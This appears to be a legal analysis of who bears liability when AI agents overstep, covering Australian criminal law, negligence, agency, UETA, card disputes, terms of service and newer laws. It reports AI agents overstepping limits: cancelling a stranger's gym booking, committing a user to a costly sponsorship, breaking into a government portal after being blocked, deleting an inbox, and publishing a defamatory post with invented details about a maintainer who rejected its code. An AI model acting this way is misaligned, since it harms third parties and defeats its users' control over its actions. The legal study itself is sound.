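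The maker of the gym's software could have prevented the removal with a few lines of code. The gym is also the easiest party for the removed member to claim against, because they have a contract. The obvious defence is that failing to secure a system is different from misusing it. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the gym alone, but a poor one to a member who relied on the gym to keep the system secure. The airline in the Instinct flight case has a much stronger defence, since its system carried out a request made through a customer's own account.

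### Criminal offences in Australia

Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code makes it an offence to access or modify restricted data without authorisation, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. The prosecution has to prove five things:

1. The accused caused access to, or modification of, data held in a computer.
2. An access control system, such as a login, restricted access to that data.
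3. The accused was not entitled to cause the access or modification.
4. The accused intended to cause it.
5. The accused knew that it was unauthorised.

Victoria, where the gym is, has a very similar offence with the same maximum penalty. One possible defence is that the data was not restricted, according to *Unauthorised Access to or Modification of Restricted Data* by the Melbourne defence lawyer Bill Doogue.

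Andrew's case would raise that defence. Members presumably had to log in, but the server reportedly let any logged-in member cancel any reservation. A defence lawyer would argue that nothing restricted Andrew's access to the data. A prosecutor would answer that the login was the access control system, and that Andrew's login was never meant to cover other members' reservations.

The other physical elements would be easier to prove. Removing an entry from a database counts as modifying data, and Andrew was not entitled to remove this one. Under the Code, a person causes a modification if their conduct substantially contributes to it. Andrew had connected the assistant to his account and asked about moving up the list, which might well be enough even though he never sent the cancellation himself.

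#### Before he read the message

The case against Andrew fails because he lacked the required intention. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *5.2 Intention*, a guide to the Code for legal practitioners, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or know that it is certain to follow. Someone who consciously takes an unjustified risk may be reckless, but does not intend the result. By his own account, Andrew asked whether he could move up and was alarmed to learn how it had happened. He neither meant to remove anybody nor knew that he was about to.

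He also lacked the necessary knowledge. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers, the Code defines knowledge as awareness that something exists or will exist in the ordinary course of events. He could not know that a removal was unauthorised before he knew it would happen. A user who only vaguely suspected that their assistant might misbehave would also lack this knowledge.

The Code also contains a more serious offence, punishable by ten years in prison, for modifying data while being reckless about whether this will impair it. Recklessness is enough only for the impairment, so the prosecution would still have to prove that Andrew knew the modification was unauthorised.

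#### After he read the message

The accused must have had the intention at the time of the act, so learning about the removal afterwards is not enough. Staying in third place would not be a new offence either, because it modifies nothing.

He would be in a very different position if he had replied "do it again". By then he knew that the assistant was cancelling other people's places, and no gym member could seriously think this was allowed. All the mental elements would be present, even though software would send the request. "Keep going" would probably be enough too, if he knew how the assistant would do it.

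Andrew asked the assistant to undo the change, which meant altering the stranger's entry a second time without the gym's permission. He seems very unlikely to be prosecuted for that, but calling the gym would have been safer.

The early bookings could have been a greater legal risk for him than the removal. If the assistant offered him a class beyond the gym's limit and he accepted, he knew about the limit before the assistant made the booking, so his state of mind would be much easier to prove. His lawyer could still argue that a booking from his own account was not an unauthorised modification. The reports conflict on whether any such booking took place.

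#### When a company runs the agent

Prosecutors would have a similar problem with a company whose agent broke into a system without being told to. Patrick (2026), in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?*, describes an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending in June 2026. When it was blocked from some of the information, it gained unauthorised access to an Australian government Medicare portal. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya sees the same difficulty in OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, an AI company. No individual directed the activity, so it is uncertain how existing cybercrime laws apply.

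A company is somewhat more exposed to criminal liability than Andrew, because the Australian Code also lets prosecutors prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A developer that kept running agents after several break-ins would have to explain why that did not mean it tolerated them.

### Negligence

Negligence does not require intention. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence is hard to apply to users because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, which makes its actions hard to foresee. Some steps are foreseeable, though. An agent told to send an email will open the mail program, write some text and press send.

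The user's liability depends a lot on how specifically they must have foreseen the harm. Andrew could have predicted that an assistant with his login might do something he didn't want, but not that the gym's server would skip one particular check. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a proposal that courts use a general test of foreseeability, since failures of this kind are foreseeable as a class even when the details are not. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but objects that it does not show how to divide the fault. The general test still seems right for judging a user's precautions, because the obvious precaution, requiring confirmation before any change, guards against the whole class of failures.

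Users will find it harder to plead ignorance as cases accumulate. Andrew had described his booking by April 2026. In August the Australian Signals Directorate advised people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly where other users may be involved, so anyone who repeats Andrew's experiment now does so after an official warning. Mishcon de Reya expects the Hugging Face intrusion to make it harder for organisations to plead ignorance too.

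Under Victorian law, a court deciding whether someone was careless weighs the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of avoiding it and the social value of the activity. Asking the assistant for a plan first would have taken Andrew a few seconds, but the harm he risked was small.

The biggest obstacle to a negligence claim is the type and size of the loss. Australian and English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the parties had some special relationship. The removed member lost only a chance of getting into a gym class. Even a guaranteed place might be worth just $25, which is less than a lawyer would charge for a first letter.

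#### Yao's test

Yao proposes that courts use the log of the exchange between user and assistant to find where the assistant departed from its task. An interaction can be tool use, where the human controls each step, or collaborative planning, where the human sets the aim and the AI works out the method. The interaction becomes "autonomous drift" when the AI takes an unapproved direction without checking. In the gym case, Andrew and his assistant were arguably planning together until the assistant cancelled a stranger's place, which began the autonomous drift.

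Yao compares an assistant's drift to an employee's departure from work. Under an old rule, an employer is liable for a delivery driver's careless driving on the job, but not on a long private excursion, known as a frolic. If the assistant's drift counted as a frolic, the loss would shift from the user, perhaps to the product's maker.

This comparison may not help users as much as Yao hopes, because overreach by definition serves the user's task. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus, which his employer had expressly forbidden. The court still held the company liable because he had done it to win passengers for the company. Andrew's assistant acted to get him into a class, so it seems closer to the bus driver than to an employee on a private trip. A better argument for users is that, unlike employers, they can't train the assistant and usually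 have no insurance against what it does.

The log is also unreliable evidence, because OpenClaw keeps its records on the user's own computer and a user facing a claim has a motive to delete them. Yao's proposed standard for developers includes forensic logging, which would help only if the user couldn't easily tamper with the log.

### Apparent authority and ratification

Contracts raise a different problem, because an outsider may have relied on what the assistant agreed to. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, also called ostensible authority, a principal can be bound by a deal they never authorised. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out two requirements. The principal's words or conduct must have represented to the outsider that the agent had authority, and the outsider must have reasonably relied on that representation. An agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming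 to be authorised.

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to a New York Times report that Yao summarises, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman while Heyneman slept and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

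The businessman could argue that Heyneman, by letting the agent write to people and negotiate for him, represented that it could make deals. Heyneman could answer that somebody who sends an assistant to arrange meetings has not represented that it can spend $31,000, and that a sensible person would have checked. Heyneman has the better argument, particularly if the businessman knew he was dealing with software. Heyneman would have had a weaker case against paying a $50 registration fee.

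If a human assistant had signed the sponsorship without authority, the businessman could have sought compensation from the assistant. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the simpler example of an agent who overspends by $50 and must pay the difference. Software has no money of its own, so if the user isn't bound either, the outsider bears the loss unless the maker pays.

This gives courts a reason to bind the person who deployed the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that they will, because a court is likely to treat a model as its deployer's instrument even though the model cannot legally consent to be anyone's agent. The book's example is a government department that configured a system, gave it credentials and presented it to citizens as acting for the department. The case for binding a consumer who recently installed an app is weaker, because the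 consumer has done much less of this.

Apparent authority is hardly relevant in the gym case, because the booking system received ordinary requests from Andrew's account, with no sign that an assistant was involved. A gym in that position would rely on its membership terms, which commonly make members responsible for any activity under their login.

#### Keeping a place gained by overreach

People can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Under the American Restatement, a person ratifies an act done on their behalf by openly accepting it, or by acting in a way that makes sense only if they accept it, such as keeping the benefit. They must know the important facts. The act then has the same legal effects as if they had authorised it from the start.

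Suppose an assistant gets its user into a class by removing a stranger from the waiting list.

| What the user does next | Has the user ratified the removal? |
|---|---|
| Attends the class without ever learning how the place came free | No |
| Learns about it, tells the gym and offers to give up the place | No |
| Notices a suspicious jump up the list and avoids asking about it | Possibly |
| Learns about it, says nothing and attends | Probably |

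Keeping the benefit of an act does not by itself ratify it. At the Melbourne gym, the members in second and third place also moved up, but the assistant had not acted for them, so they had nothing to ratify. Andrew objected as soon as he found out. He remained third only because the assistant couldn't reverse the change, so his position is poor evidence that he accepted it. If he had kept quiet and later taken a place in the class, his case would have belonged in the last row of the table.

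Ratification would make the user liable to the removed member for what the assistant did. It would not make the removal rightful, because later approval cannot authorise an act the user had no right to order. It also would not create a criminal intention that did not exist at the time.

A technical objection to this is that only an agent's acts can be ratified, and software is not legally an agent. A court that took the objection seriously could reach much the same result by treating the user's silence as evidence of what they had wanted from the start.

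### Contracts made by electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, covers contracts made by software. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a human reviewing it. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the terms.

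A user therefore can't escape a booking just by proving they never saw it. The other side still has to show that the assistant's act counts as the user's. The official commentary starts from the idea that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results. It also allows for the possibility that AI might one day act autonomously, and leaves courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Under UETA, a person who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must promptly report the error, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. For example, someone who types 11 tickets instead of 1 on a site with no review page can avoid buying the other ten.

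The rule fits an assistant's mistake poorly for two reasons:

- It covers an error that an individual makes with the other side's software. If an assistant orders 11 tickets, the error came from the buyer's own software.
- Most shops show a review page before the final button, which is a chance to correct the error. The assistant clicks past it, so the shop has done its part although the human never saw the page.

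A court could stretch the rule by treating the assistant's error as the user's own, which would be consistent with how it treats the assistant's purchases. The claim would still fail at most shops because they have a review page. The user would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely helps when only one side was mistaken. The main exceptions are where the other side knew or should have known about the mistake, or where enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An order for 11 tickets in one name for the same seat might qualify, but a booking for two on a Friday gives a restaurant no reason to suspect a mistake.

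### Disputed card charges

Most users will ask their bank for a refund before they think about contract law. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for such purchases murky. They are less clear than the protections against card theft because US rules depend on whether the person who used the card had authority, and users have usually given the assistant their card.

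| | Credit card | Debit card or bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Who made an unauthorised payment | Someone other than the cardholder, without actual, implied or apparent authority | Someone other than the account holder, without actual authority |
| Benefit to the customer | None | None |
| Effect of handing over the card or login | May create apparent authority | Payments count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are |
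| Customer's share of an unauthorised loss | Up to $50 | $50 for a lost or stolen card reported within two business days, more after that |

The debit rule is especially hard on users. Under regulators' commentary, customers who lend a debit card to a relative or colleague who then spends more than agreed bear the whole loss until they notify the bank. A user who saves a debit card with an assistant seems to be in much the same position.

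The user's claim fails under the rules as written, even though an assistant, unlike a relative, is not a person. If the assistant is only the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit thought in the Amazon case, then the user made the payment. If the company running the assistant made the payment, the user had given that company the card. The claim could succeed only if the bank or a court read the rules more generously.

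Credit cards protect customers slightly more, but *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991) suggests the difference is small. A company gave a pilot a fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 to it for other flights. A federal appeals court held that the charges were not unauthorised, because handing over the card had given the pilot apparent authority, and sellers could not see the company's limits on its use.

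#### The $200 restaurant charge

If the Instinct user who reported a $200 restaurant fee had saved a credit card with Instinct and the restaurant charged it, he could easily meet one half of the test, since he got no dinner. The other half would be harder to meet, because his instructions to Instinct were private and the restaurant saw a customer's details with a working card.

His position would be worse with a debit card, because he had supplied the card and had presumably not told his bank that Instinct was no longer allowed to use it. Telling the bank afterwards would protect him only against later charges. If he paid the fee himself when the restaurant asked for it, he clearly authorised the payment.

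He might do better to dispute the fee itself. If the restaurant never showed the fee during the booking, he can argue that neither he nor the assistant accepted it. If it did show the fee, his best claim is against the company behind Instinct, because the restaurant kept a table for him and lost other customers.

A dispute over the eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought for Geoffrey Fowler would also fail because he received a benefit when they arrived, unless he refused them. But OpenAI admitted that Operator should have asked first, and that admission would be useful evidence in a claim against the company.

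Better records may not change these outcomes. When someone disputes a purchase, Google's payment protocol can show what each participant saw, as reported in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). According to the article's headline, though, this is no help when an agent buys something its user did not approve. If a user signed an approval for shoes and the agent bought a sponsorship, a record can prove the discrepancy, but someone still has to decide who pays.

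### What the assistants' own terms provide

The maker's terms of service limit how much a user can recover from it. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers capped its total liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms that year set the cap at $100 or six months' payments. Under either cap, Fowler could have recovered his $31.43 in full. A user on a free plan who was charged a $200 restaurant fee could have recovered at most $100, and only after proving that the company was at fault.

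OpenClaw's open-source licence goes further, supplying the software "as is" and excluding all liability for its developers. This is standard for free software, and it would be strange to make a volunteer pay for a user's flight. But in practice it leaves OpenClaw users with nobody to claim against except the companies that supplied the model or the booking site.

These terms don't always hold. In Australia, a business has to provide consumer services with due care and skill, and a term excluding this duty is void. British law has a similar rule. The terms also bind only those who accepted them, so no liability cap in Andrew's agreement with Anthropic could limit a claim by the member his assistant removed.

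Direct Message News argues that the real bet on Instinct is about who absorbs the losses, not about the model. Besides the flight and the restaurant fee, it mentions users banned from platforms, and a refund would not restore their accounts. A maker confident in its product could promise to reimburse unauthorised bookings up to, say, $500, much as some shops offer price guarantees. This would also give it a strong financial reason to add confirmation steps.

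### Newer laws

#### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. Neither a user in California nor Anthropic could therefore use that defense in a case like Andrew's.

The law does not remove every defence. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. Andrew would therefore keep his best defence in negligence, which is that he couldn't have foreseen the removal. As Yao points out, the statute does not settle how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

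The argument that AB 316 blocks had already failed in a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

#### UK guidance

In 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on consumer law for businesses that use AI agents with their customers. The CMA considers a business responsible for its agent's actions, as it would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the software. The CMA can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

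The guidance fits Air Canada's chatbot better than Andrew's assistant because it deals with agents that work for a business, whereas a personal assistant works for the customer. The guidance could still matter for the company that sells the assistant. If that company advertises that its product always asks before spending money, and the product doesn't, the advertisement may mislead consumers, though a fine would not go to the person who lost $200.

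#### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technical evidence is too difficult for the claimant, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

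The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, purely financial loss should not by itself trigger liability.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| $200 fee for a table nobody wanted | No, the loss is purely financial |
| $400 ticket that an assistant cancelled | No, the loss is purely financial |
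| A stranger's place on a gym waiting list | No, and the deleted entry was the gym's business data |
| Personal emails that an assistant deleted for good | Yes, if a defect caused it |

So the directive would miss nearly every booking case. It fits the deletion of Summer Yue's inbox better, provided that the messages were personal and she had no free way to restore them. (She would also need to be covered by EU law and using a product marketed after the start date.)

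The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw's volunteers could probably rely on this exemption, but a company that built OpenClaw into a product it sells would be liable for defects in the whole product, including OpenClaw.

A second EU law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of the gap. It would have made fault-based claims easier to bring, partly by making companies disclose evidence. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A European user charged a $200 restaurant fee must therefore rely on contract law and their own country's ordinary rules.

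### An agent of unknown ownership

All of these claims require a defendant. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib required a human who understood any new code to be involved in submitting it. The agent responded by researching Shambaugh online and publishing a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh wrote that the agent presented invented details as fact and that its ownership was unknown.

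Shambaugh did not know whom to write to about the post. If a newspaper had printed it, he could have written to the editor or sued the paper for defamation. He noted that whoever deploys such an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that no central company controls agents running on free software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. OpenClaw's developers could not have shut this agent down.

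Every way of tracing an agent's owner can fail. The site that hosts the agent's posts may have an email address, which a court can order it to hand over, but the agent may have created that address for itself. If the agent uses a commercial model, the model's developer has an account and a payment method on record, but the victim has to work out which developer to ask. If the owner runs an openly available model at home, there may be no such record. Each step adds legal fees, and the claim may be worth very little.

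The operator of MJ Rathbun later came forward, according to the title of one of Shambaugh's follow-up posts. By the account Yao summarises, this person had given the agent broad freedom to find bugs, submit code and write a blog, had used only minimal prompts, and had not reviewed the attack before it was published. Apparently, neither the operator nor Andrew ordered the harmful act. But the operator took a more obvious risk than Andrew did with a gym class, because an agent that publishes unreviewed posts under no human's name can damage other people's reputations.

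Identification depended largely on whether the operator was willing to speak. A booking assistant is easier to trace because it normally uses its owner's account, so the gym should be able to identify Andrew from its log. But the removed member can't see that log and would need the gym's help or a court order to learn whose assistant had taken their place.
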